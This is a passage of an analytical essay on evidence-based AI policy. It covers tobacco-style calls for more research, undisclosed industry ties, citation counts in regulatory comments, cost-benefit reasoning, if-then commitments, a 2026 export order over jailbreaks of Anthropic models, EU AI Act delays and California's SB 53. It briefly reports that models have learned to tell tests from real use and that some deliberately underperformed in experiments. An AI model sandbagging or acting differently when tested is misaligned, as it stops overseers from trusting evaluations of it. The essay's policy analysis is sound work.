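The tobacco industry has kept using this tactic since the argument about whether smoking causes cancer ended. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation* found that industry respondents regularly asked the government to commission more research before making rules on e-cigarettes. One trade body wanted a study of where young people got their e-cigarettes. The answer would help the government write better rules, but the study would also take time, during which shops could carry on as before.

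Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's own projections of global warming were fairly accurate, yet fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change. To show how familiar the language has become, Casper and colleagues print three quotes without names and invite the reader to guess the subject of each. The first is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco. Another is from a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer argued that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from the letter about SB 1047 that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom.

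The quotes are hard to tell apart, but that is weak evidence that AI companies are stalling, because someone who is right to ask for more evidence would use much the same words. The case against the tobacco companies rests on private documents that revealed what the companies knew and intended. Casper and colleagues cite no AI company document comparable to the 1969 tobacco document.

S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, but later split with the company. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, since the FDA's demand for proof before a drug goes on sale protects patients. Delay helped tobacco companies because they could keep selling cigarettes in the meantime, and most AI developers can likewise keep selling their products during a delay.

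### The company ties of the "Path" authors

Casper and colleagues also found a conflict of interest in the debate over SB 1047. The 2024 "Path" article, which asked for strong evidence before highly committal policy, listed Bommasani and colleagues by their universities and research institutes alone. Five of the 17 also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect:

- Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta.
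- Fei-Fei Li had co-founded World Labs.
- Percy Liang had co-founded Together.ai.
- Ion Stoica had co-founded Databricks and Anyscale.
- Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded :probabl.

In October 2024 the group added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but the note didn't name the companies.

The complaint is fair, because readers shouldn't have to look up 17 people to find out who employs them. A legislator who read the article would have taken it for the view of disinterested academics, and might have read it differently with Meta's name on the first page. Casper and colleagues go further and call the ties "conveniently hidden", but some of these jobs were well known, and they cite nothing to show that anyone meant to conceal them.

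The follow-up that 20 academics published in *Science* in July 2025 was much more open. Its disclosures listed World Labs, Together AI, Databricks and Anyscale. They also included ties that Casper and colleagues hadn't mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta, Yejin Choi's consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's seat on the board of Inflection AI. At least eight of the 20 had a role at a technology company. The disclosures didn't mention :probabl or Pineau's role at Meta, which had ended by then.

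These ties do not seem to have led the group to argue for delay. The *Science* paper recommended that governments require major AI companies to publish more about their safety practices and give legal protection to outsiders who test their models. Five of the "Path" authors, including Li and Liang, also worked on the California report by Bommasani and colleagues that preceded SB 53.

A conflict of interest could still have affected the advice in a less obvious way, because disclosure rules for the largest labs would cost a young company such as World Labs very little. That is a reason to publish the ties, whatever one thinks of the recommendations.

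### Who cites evidence when regulators ask for it?

A more direct test of the charge is to look at what companies submit when a government asks for their views. In the US, a federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it decides. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran and colleagues, November 2026) counted the sources cited in such comments on AI.

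The study started with 13,698 comments in 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. The study excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without readable text. Of the remaining 2,664 comments, 709 came from businesses, the largest group.

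They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract every link, footnote and reference together with the sentence it supported. To check the results, they marked up 101 comments by hand. About four in five of the model's citations matched theirs, and it found between 81% and 90% of those they had marked. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain a two-to-one gap, unless the model did much worse on comments from businesses than on the rest.

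Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length. They estimate that a business's comment of average length contains about four citations, and the last column below applies their ratios to that number.

| Who wrote the comment | Citations compared with a business | Expected citations at average length |
|---|---|---|
| **Universities** | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
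| **Civil society organisations** | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| **Government bodies** | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| **Trade associations and coalitions** | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| **Businesses** | 1 | 4.0 |
| **Individuals** | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Chance could explain the differences among the top four groups, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between each of them and businesses. That gap is also large enough that a business would have to write twice as much as a university to cite as many sources, since doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4 in the same model.

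The gap is wider for scientific research. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. This is partly because universities produce research, but civil society groups also cited more than three times as many articles as businesses did.

Trade associations cited about 3.3 times as many laws and court cases as individual companies did, and 2.3 times as many government documents, but roughly the same amount of research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own position and leave the formal case to their associations. If so, it's somewhat unfair to judge companies by their own comments alone. But a court case can establish what an agency has the power to do without providing any evidence about what AI does, so the associations' figure of 1.67 probably overstates how much evidence about AI they contribute.

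### Preprints and self-citation

Preprints, which are released before peer review, made up 41.9% of all citations to research. The share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter, including businesses. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 had later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication.

Businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did, although Tran and colleagues had expected them to because an earlier study found this in the food industry. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 averaged about 55 self-citations each, compared with 2.3 for the other commenters. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

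Businesses did stand out for citing preprints of their own research. Preprints made up 64.1% of the research of their own that they cited, compared with 38.5% for universities. This finding rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. In their discussion, they also write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their figures don't support this. Of the research that universities cited, 40.3% was their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses.

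### Too little evidence for capture

In "information capture", a form of regulatory capture, companies submit so much technical material that regulators come to depend on them. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone have this effect in AI, since businesses supplied less material than universities and civil society.

Businesses may not need comments, however. Tran and colleagues point out that AI companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Comments also don't always matter much. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues cite, Alexander Love found that agencies made no change to the binding text about two thirds of the times they cited a comment.

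They also think the low count "conflicts deeply" with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policymaking, and describe those calls as a potential delay tactic. There is a conflict if the companies calling for evidence are the same ones that cite little of it, but the study doesn't show this. It counts any company that wrote to an agency about AI as a "business", which could include a bank or a hospital chain as well as OpenAI, and the published results don't separate out the frontier labs or AI investors. A better test would count the evidence cited by companies that have publicly demanded it.

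Citations are also an imperfect measure of evidence. Suppose a lab writes in its comment that a safeguard blocked 97% of attempts to misuse its model, but gives no link. That number may be more useful to a regulator than ten links to newspaper articles, but it would add nothing to the citation count. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which a company can supply from its own records. Tran and colleagues also excluded attachments, so a report appended to a comment wouldn't count either.

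A long list of sources doesn't mean that the sources are good. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) assessed the 74 pieces of evidence that tobacco companies cited against plain cigarette packs in Britain in 2012, and found the quality poor. Tran and colleagues didn't examine what each source contained or whether it supported the sentence that cited it. More than half of the 26,540 citations went to websites, which could be anything from a technical report to a company blog. One of their models also covers only 26 dockets, so some of the results may describe a narrower set of rules than the figure of 40 suggests.

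The pattern resembles the one in tobacco. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* covers 57 submissions on e-cigarette rules in New Zealand. Health organisations cited an average of 9.6 peer-reviewed sources each, compared with 2.1 for industry organisations. But businesses in general may cite few peer-reviewed sources, whether or not they are trying to delay a rule. To find out, someone would have to count the citations in submissions from an industry that wanted the proposed rule.

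### When the other side asks for the evidence

Unlike comments, which show what companies volunteer, court cases show what they do when an opponent asks for something specific. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe companies arguing that the other side hasn't shown why it needs access to a system, when the information that would show this is inside the system. They call the result the "privatization of proof".

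The clearest example from Cen and colleagues is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence in criminal cases. In 21 of the 24 proceedings the researchers found, courts refused defendants' requests to have its source code examined. A court in California considered published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies sufficient. A New Jersey court disagreed and noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

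The New Jersey defendant could explain why the code mattered much more easily than most defendants could, because another court had already opened the code of a similar program, FST. An audit had found that FST left out some of the DNA data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt, which nobody could have learned from the published description.

DNA software is very different from a frontier model, and a court may have good legal reasons to refuse access. Labs also have good reasons for some secrecy. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, for example, there was a dispute over whether users' privacy should prevent access to OpenAI's logs. But a regulator could face the same circular problem if officials had to demonstrate marginal risk before they could demand the company data that would demonstrate it.

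### Replies to the charge

A bad motive doesn't make a claim false. Whether SB 1047's tests were immature didn't depend on who said so or what they stood to gain. Motive matters more when nobody can check the claim. If a company reports that it tested a model privately and found no danger, readers have to rely on its word, so they have good reason to ask what it would lose by reporting the opposite. For the same reason, undisclosed ties damage an article's credibility more when it rests on its authors' judgement than when it publishes its data.

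In the Scottish consultation on e-cigarettes, the industry argued that regulators should compare the products with smoking instead of treating them in isolation. This argument helps the companies, but it is also reasonable, because a rule that drove people from e-cigarettes back to cigarettes could do more harm than good.

Bad rules can do harm in AI too, as Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2024. A requirement could take engineers away from more useful safety work or keep a helpful medical product off the market, and such harms are easy to overlook because nobody sees the product that never appeared. Casper and colleagues partly agree, accepting that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with their systems. But they consider it a reason to adopt rules on testing and documentation, because those would improve understanding. Their charge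 is therefore strongest against people who cite a lack of evidence to oppose disclosure.

The labs can also point out that they publish findings against their interest. By mid-2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were reporting some test results on risks such as biological weapons, and Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their ratings of that risk for newer models. Tobacco companies, by contrast, publicly denied what their scientists told them in private. Hiscott accepts that this limits the comparison with tobacco, but suggests that AI companies may emphasise the danger to present themselves as the only people able to handle it, which could give them more control over their own oversight.

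That explanation fits general warnings better than specific results. A chief executive who says that AI could be catastrophic makes the product sound powerful and gives up little. But a company that reports a dangerous ability in a model it's about to sell may have to add safeguards, delay the release or answer questions from regulators, so such reports are decent evidence of good faith.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company publishes all its evidence, because they can't count the results that stay private. WIRED's sources alleged that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. Most scored poorly on explaining how they reduced risks, and they revealed least about how people used their models after release. Laws such as SB 53 have since made some disclosures compulsory,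 so companies probably disclose more now.

### Telling a sincere demand from a stalling one

Sincere requests for evidence and those meant to delay use the same words, so it helps to ask what finding would be enough and whether whoever is asking supports the measures that could produce it. Naming a threshold isn't sufficient by itself. The tobacco industry set one, a doubling of risk, that was higher than the increase studies of second-hand smoke had found.

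The "Path" article supported new evidence by favouring transparency and the reporting of harms, but it was less clear about what evidence would be enough. It ended with four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and a taxonomy of possible policies, which Casper and colleagues call "unworkably vague". They point out that a large database of AI risks already existed when the article appeared, so someone could say that researchers had already reached the first milestone or that they never would. An opponent of regulation could use such a vague goal to delay a decision indefinitely, even if its writers didn't intend that.

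a16z's position is harder to defend. Casado never said what result would justify a new rule, and although the firm later supported some federal testing, its transparency proposal left out safety test results and records of misuse. Adding those two items would cost the largest developers little, since they already collect much of this information, and would make the firm's demand for evidence considerably more convincing.

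## How should a government decide when it cannot wait for the evidence?

Even when a request for evidence is sincere, a government must decide what to do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI models change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Acting early may lock in a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition put the danger of waiting more strongly. In a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote in their California report, it warned that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly.

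A United Nations scientific panel made the same point in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel is not quite independent of the Safety Report, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

The government can err by imposing a needless rule or by missing a harm. Rules based on computing power show how the first error can happen. SB 1047 selected models mainly by the computation used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a threshold based on training alone may now miss some capable models. The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is closer to the second error, since Britain's cyber agency announced it about two months after it began.

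Better evidence makes a government less likely to miss harms or impose needless rules. Without it, a government that lowers its bar for action will miss fewer harms but impose more needless rules, and raising the bar has the opposite effect.

### Comparing the expected loss with the cost

The simplest way to set the bar is to compare averages. A government should adopt a rule if:

**probability of harm × size of loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the rule**

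Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that does $50 billion of damage. The average loss is then $1 billion a year, so a rule that removed 30% of the risk would be worth $300 million a year. If the rule cost $100 million a year, the government should adopt it, because the average net gain would be $200 million a year.

Nobody knows the real probability, but officials can calculate how high it must be for the rule to break even. With the other figures fixed, the answer is 0.67% a year, or one in 150. Officials who disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 4% therefore don't need to settle the question, because the rule passes the test either way.

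The test treats a certain loss of $1 billion and a 2% chance of losing $50 billion as equally bad, though most people would pay more to avoid the second. It also ignores that developers would bear most of the cost of the rule, while the attack would mostly hurt other people.

Very large losses cause a different problem. If the attack would do $5 trillion of damage, the same rule breaks even when the chance of an attack is one in 15,000 a year. No one can tell whether the true chance is higher or lower than that, so anyone who assumes a large enough disaster can justify almost any rule.

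### What it is worth to learn first

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the rule does nothing, perhaps because attackers can switch to models it doesn't cover. If the government adopts it permanently, the average gain falls to $50 million a year (half of $300 million, minus the $100 million cost).

The government could instead wait a year and learn from another country's experience. It would gain nothing in the first year. After that it would adopt the rule only if it worked, so it would have an even chance of gaining $200 million a year, or $100 million a year on average.

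A third option is to adopt the rule now, measure its effect during the first year and repeal it if it has none.

| Choice | First year | Each later year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopt for good** | $50 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| **Wait a year, then decide** | $0 | $100 million | $900 million |
| **Adopt, measure, repeal if useless** | $50 million | $100 million | $950 million |

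Waiting is better than a permanent rule in this case, which is the best argument for gathering more evidence first. But waiting helps only if the evidence arrives, because the government goes without the rule in the meantime.

The third option also has conditions. Companies may have to spend money upfront that they can't recover, such as on new record-keeping systems. In this example, waiting becomes the better choice if that spending exceeds $100 million, because there is an even chance it would all be wasted. Repeal also has to be realistic. Auditors who earn fees from a rule will want to keep it, and so may companies that have already paid to comply and want newer competitors to pay too.

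*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends "adaptive governance", which is close to the third option. Institutions would act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their controls.

### Why a quiet year shows little

All this depends on the first year's results being informative. For a common harm such as fraud, they probably would be, since a 30% fall in many thousands of cases would be easy to detect.

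For a rare disaster, however, a year without one is only weak evidence that a rule works. If the risk is 2% a year without the rule and 1.4% with a rule that works, the rule raises the chance of aquiet year only from 98% to 98.6%. An official who started out 50% confident that the rule works should be about 50.2% confident after one quiet year, and only 58% confident after 50.

A disaster wouldn't settle the question either. Even a rule that works leaves 70% of the risk in place, so a disaster in the first year should lower the official's confidence that the rule works only to about 41%. In practice the official would learn even less, because the models would keep changing.

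So for rare disasters the third option mostly amounts to the first, a permanent rule adopted on a guess. A government can avoid this by measuring something that happens more often than the disaster, as aviation regulators do when they study near misses. For AI, this could be how often testers get past a model's safeguards. If a rule halves that rate, it has probably made an attack less likely, though nobody could say by how much.

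### Precaution

Supporters of precaution would act before the evidence is in. The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, in which governments agreed that a lack of "full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is fairly modest, since it rules out one excuse for delay but still requires the measures to be cost-effective.

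Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology, as the FDA does with drugs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong version gives no guidance, because rules create risks too. A government that refused to take any serious risk could neither allow a potentially dangerous AI model nor block it, since blocking it could delay a medical treatment or deny defenders a tool for finding security holes before attackers do.

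The case for precaution is strongest when the harm is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if one choice can't be undone and more information is coming, it's worth giving up some benefit to keep the other choice open. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so it makes sense to demand more evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one. The same reasoning counts against a rule that would be very hard to repeal.

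### Doubting the probabilities

Casado and others want proof of harm before any new rule. This is reasonable when harms start small, are easy to see and can be compensated, because the government can respond after the first few cases, but it doesn't work when the first case is catastrophic.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful argument in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but no past cases are similar enough. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on forecasters' judgement, but nobody can check how good they are at predicting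 events of this kind.

The forecasts vary widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies, such as stronger cyber defences, that would do some good even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible.

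They are right that these numbers aren't measurements, and their warning matters most when the result of the calculation depends entirely on an enormous loss. But a government can't avoid making some judgement about the risk. If it rejects the invented $100 million rule but accepts the other figures, it is acting as if the chance of an attack were below one in 150. The political argument also applies to the optimistic estimate, because the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it.

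This advice is most useful for cheap measures that have other benefits. It is much less useful for measures like Amodei's proposed waiting period, whose value depends almost entirely on the disputed risk.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company or government decides in advance how it will respond if a specified finding appears. Transformer credits the idea to METR, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government, among others. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. The developer could deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

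Until a model reaches that point, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary therefore gives up little by accepting the commitment, because they expect it never to take effect. Agreeing to it in advance also saves time. Transformer warned that legislation might take another 24 months if lawmakers started work only after a model had reached that point.

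**Who sets the trigger?** Companies can set it voluntarily, the law can require them to write commitments and keep them, or the government can write the commitments itself. Transformer preferred the second option, which SB 1047 had used, because it expected companies under competitive pressure to break voluntary promises and thought governments knew too little to put specific triggers into law.

This seems a fair compromise for 2024, but it lets a company choose the level of risk at which it must act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and they differ widely. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model if its risk is "high" and stops development if the risk is "critical". xAI bases its thresholds on scores in public benchmarks. The frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation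 and nuclear power. Outsiders have also had few ways to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

A government has less of a conflict of interest, but it may keep its threshold for acting secret, and then voters can't judge it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it publicly.

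People will often dispute a test, because a model can pass it and still be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become better at telling tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. It also describes a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores hardly changed. Tests can also wrongly flag a safe model as dangerous.

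A commitment therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results, which again means deciding who bears the burden of proof. In 2025 several developers couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons, so they added safeguards as a precaution. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues later found that models gave novices no clear benefit, so the safeguards may have been unnecessary at the time. Adding them was still reasonable, because the developers didn't yet have that result and could have removed the safeguards later.

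It would also help to settle in advance who decides a dispute, how long they have, and what restrictions apply in the meantime. A temporary restriction with a deadline is much less burdensome than a permanent one, so weaker evidence can justify it.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was a letter addressed only to Anthropic. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called it unprecedented to use export controls on AI models and on access to them. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

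The company's technical staff met officials three days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026). In late June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

There was very little public evidence for the order, and the government didn't publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the concern was about reported ways of "jailbreaking" its models, or getting around their safeguards. Even the letter gave no details of the method, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), an unsigned tracker of government actions. Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026),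 a Reuters story, mentioned wider worries that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

From this, an outsider can't tell what a user could do after a jailbreak, how reliably the method worked, or whether it also worked on rival models. If it did, withdrawing these two models would have removed much less of the risk.

The reasons for lifting the order are about as vague. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs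 export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The public therefore can't assume that several agencies checked the evidence.

The order could still have been right. A 19-day interruption is mostly reversible, so it needs less evidence than a permanent ban. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it cost Anthropic and its customers $20 million a day, or $380 million in total. A 1% chance of preventing $38 billion of damage would have justified that cost. Nobody outside the government and the company can say whether the order's expected benefit was close to $380 million.

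The order's scope is harder to defend given what is known. It targeted foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too. If the problem was a flaw in the safeguards, fixing the flaw would address it for users of any nationality.

Officials had a good reason to keep the method secret while it still worked, since publishing it would have helped attackers. That reason doesn't justify withholding what type of harm they feared or how they confirmed that the fix was good enough. Without this information, the public record is equally consistent with the government catching a serious danger in time and with it overreacting and backing down. The order worked like an if-then commitment that left out the triggering condition, so other developers can't tell what would lead to another order.

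### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union had already adopted rules for AI but chose to delay them. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They were due to apply a year later to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

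The European Union's final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before the first original deadline.

The regulation gives practical reasons for delay. The technical standards that help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. The regulation doesn't argue that high-risk AI has turned out to be safer than legislators thought. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists the same bottlenecks. Anyone can check these facts, and they are a good argument for some delay, because it is hard to prepare for a rule before anyone has finished explaining how to meet it.

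The evidence is much weaker on whether the delay would do more good than harm. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) drew on several consultations, including one with 513 responses and a panel of 106 small and medium-sized companies. Otherwise, it relied mainly on internal analysis. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested".

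The European Commission could have compared a long delay with obvious alternatives, such as a shorter delay, a delay for small companies only, or starting on time and treating early mistakes leniently.

The European Commission estimated that its AI proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, but that estimate covers all the proposed changes, not just the delay. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the savings estimates for the EU's wider digital package overly simplistic and one-sided.

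The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accepted that postponing the rules could delay the protection of fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly. It did not estimate how many people would go without protection, though the staff could have made a rough calculation. Elsewhere in the document, they assumed that 222,750 companies use AI, that a third of these develop it, and that a tenth of the developers provide high-risk systems, which makes about 7,400 providers. They could have multiplied this by the extra cost of complying without standards, then compared the result with a guess at how many people faulty systems would wrongly turn down for jobs or loans, which would have given critics numbers to dispute.

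The Commission has also hurried proposals on subjects other than AI. The European Ombudsman found, in *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, that the Commission had skipped parts of its own rules on evidence-based lawmaking for proposals on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling. That finding doesn't cover the AI proposal, but it suggests that urgency has become a common reason for doing without the usual analysis.

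The European Commission originally wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards or other support. That would have been a kind of if-then commitment, but industry would have partly controlled the trigger, because companies help write European standards and some would gain from finishing late. The fixed dates in the final law avoid this problem, although the standards could be late again.

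The delay is also less reversible than it looks. A company that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Some hiring software could therefore stay outside the rules for years after December 2027.

The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Legislators had plenty of evidence for the ban because victims can often see the images. Job applicants rejected by a faulty system seldom have such proof, so a government that waits for visible harm will tend to protect them last.

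## Can rules be written to produce the missing evidence?

A government that can't wait for evidence about AI may still be able to make companies produce it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, usually by requiring tests, records or reports. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. SB 1047 contained both types, prohibiting the release of unreasonably risky models and requiring developers to write safety protocols.

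Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules. Developers hold most of the missing information, so waiting won't help regulators unless someone makes the developers share it.

Mistakes in process rules also tend to do less harm. If regulators used a computing-power threshold to decide which models companies may sell, they could block safe models and miss dangerous ones. If they used it only to decide which models a company has to register, a mistake would mean some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues call the cost of that paperwork "practically negligible". They give no figure, but they are probably right for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

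The line between the two types is blurry, though. A rule that outsiders must test each model before release is a process rule, but if the tests take three months, it works like a three-month ban.

### What the rules would require

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives, which fall into four groups:

- Governments would set up institutes to study risks and test models.
- Developers would register their frontier models and document each model's intended behaviour, their security measures, their computing resources and any procedure for shutting a model down.
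- Developers would assess the risks themselves, have independent experts do the same, publish a plan for reducing the risks, and report on how people use the model after release.
- To keep all this honest, the public would get redacted versions of the documents and the authorities full ones. Courts could compare one developer's safety records with another's. Companies would also label AI-generated content, report serious incidents and leave whistleblowers alone.

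"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policy goals that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of them, while the United States and Britain each met only the goal of having an AI governance institute. None of the seven jurisdictions it covers fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare one developer's safety records with another's.

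At present, the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from writing dangers down. If every developer had to keep safety records, a company with thin ones would look careless in court next to its competitors. That could improve safety practices without the government specifying any.

The 2025 *Science* paper by Bommasani and colleagues addresses many of the same issues. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, and that developers and testers publish the test conditions, such as who paid the testers and whether they could disclose bad results. It also recommends that companies disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to governments, since journalists and academics often find harms first. On monitoring after release, the paper notes that nobody has settled who should report a harm, what counts as one, or who should receive the report.

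Outside researchers would get legal protection. To measure how easily someone can misuse a model, a researcher often has to get around its safeguards, which breaks most companies' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

The paper's two remaining recommendations don't depend on the companies. One is to strengthen defences that would help with or without AI, such as more secure software or checks by firms that sell biological materials. The other is to build scientific consensus through bodies like the UN's climate panel, though the quality of that consensus would be limited by the data the experts have seen.

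### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 has applied this approach to frontier labs since January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" principle of the California Report, under which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies.

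California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover internal governance, independent assessments, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*). Before each release, developers must also publish a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments for the model. They must send the state's emergency office, Cal OES, summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). They must report serious incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and fines can reach $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

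It's hard to say how much of the published material exists because of the law. Twelve companies already had safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and Anthropic publishes a report with each model and a wider risk report every three to six months under its own policy (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Just before SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed those 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). One way to find out would be to repeat that assessment. If the same companies scored much higher now, the law would be a plausible reason.

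The incident reports are even harder to judge from outside. The statute, available on Counsel Stack, exempts them from public-records requests, and the public has had no official summary in the first year because the state's anonymised yearly summaries begin only in January 2027. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

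Verification is the weaker half of "trust but verify". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the same weakness bothers people closer to the law. The group quotes Newsom himself saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Relying on whistleblowers is also risky because, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

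### The hack that nobody had to report

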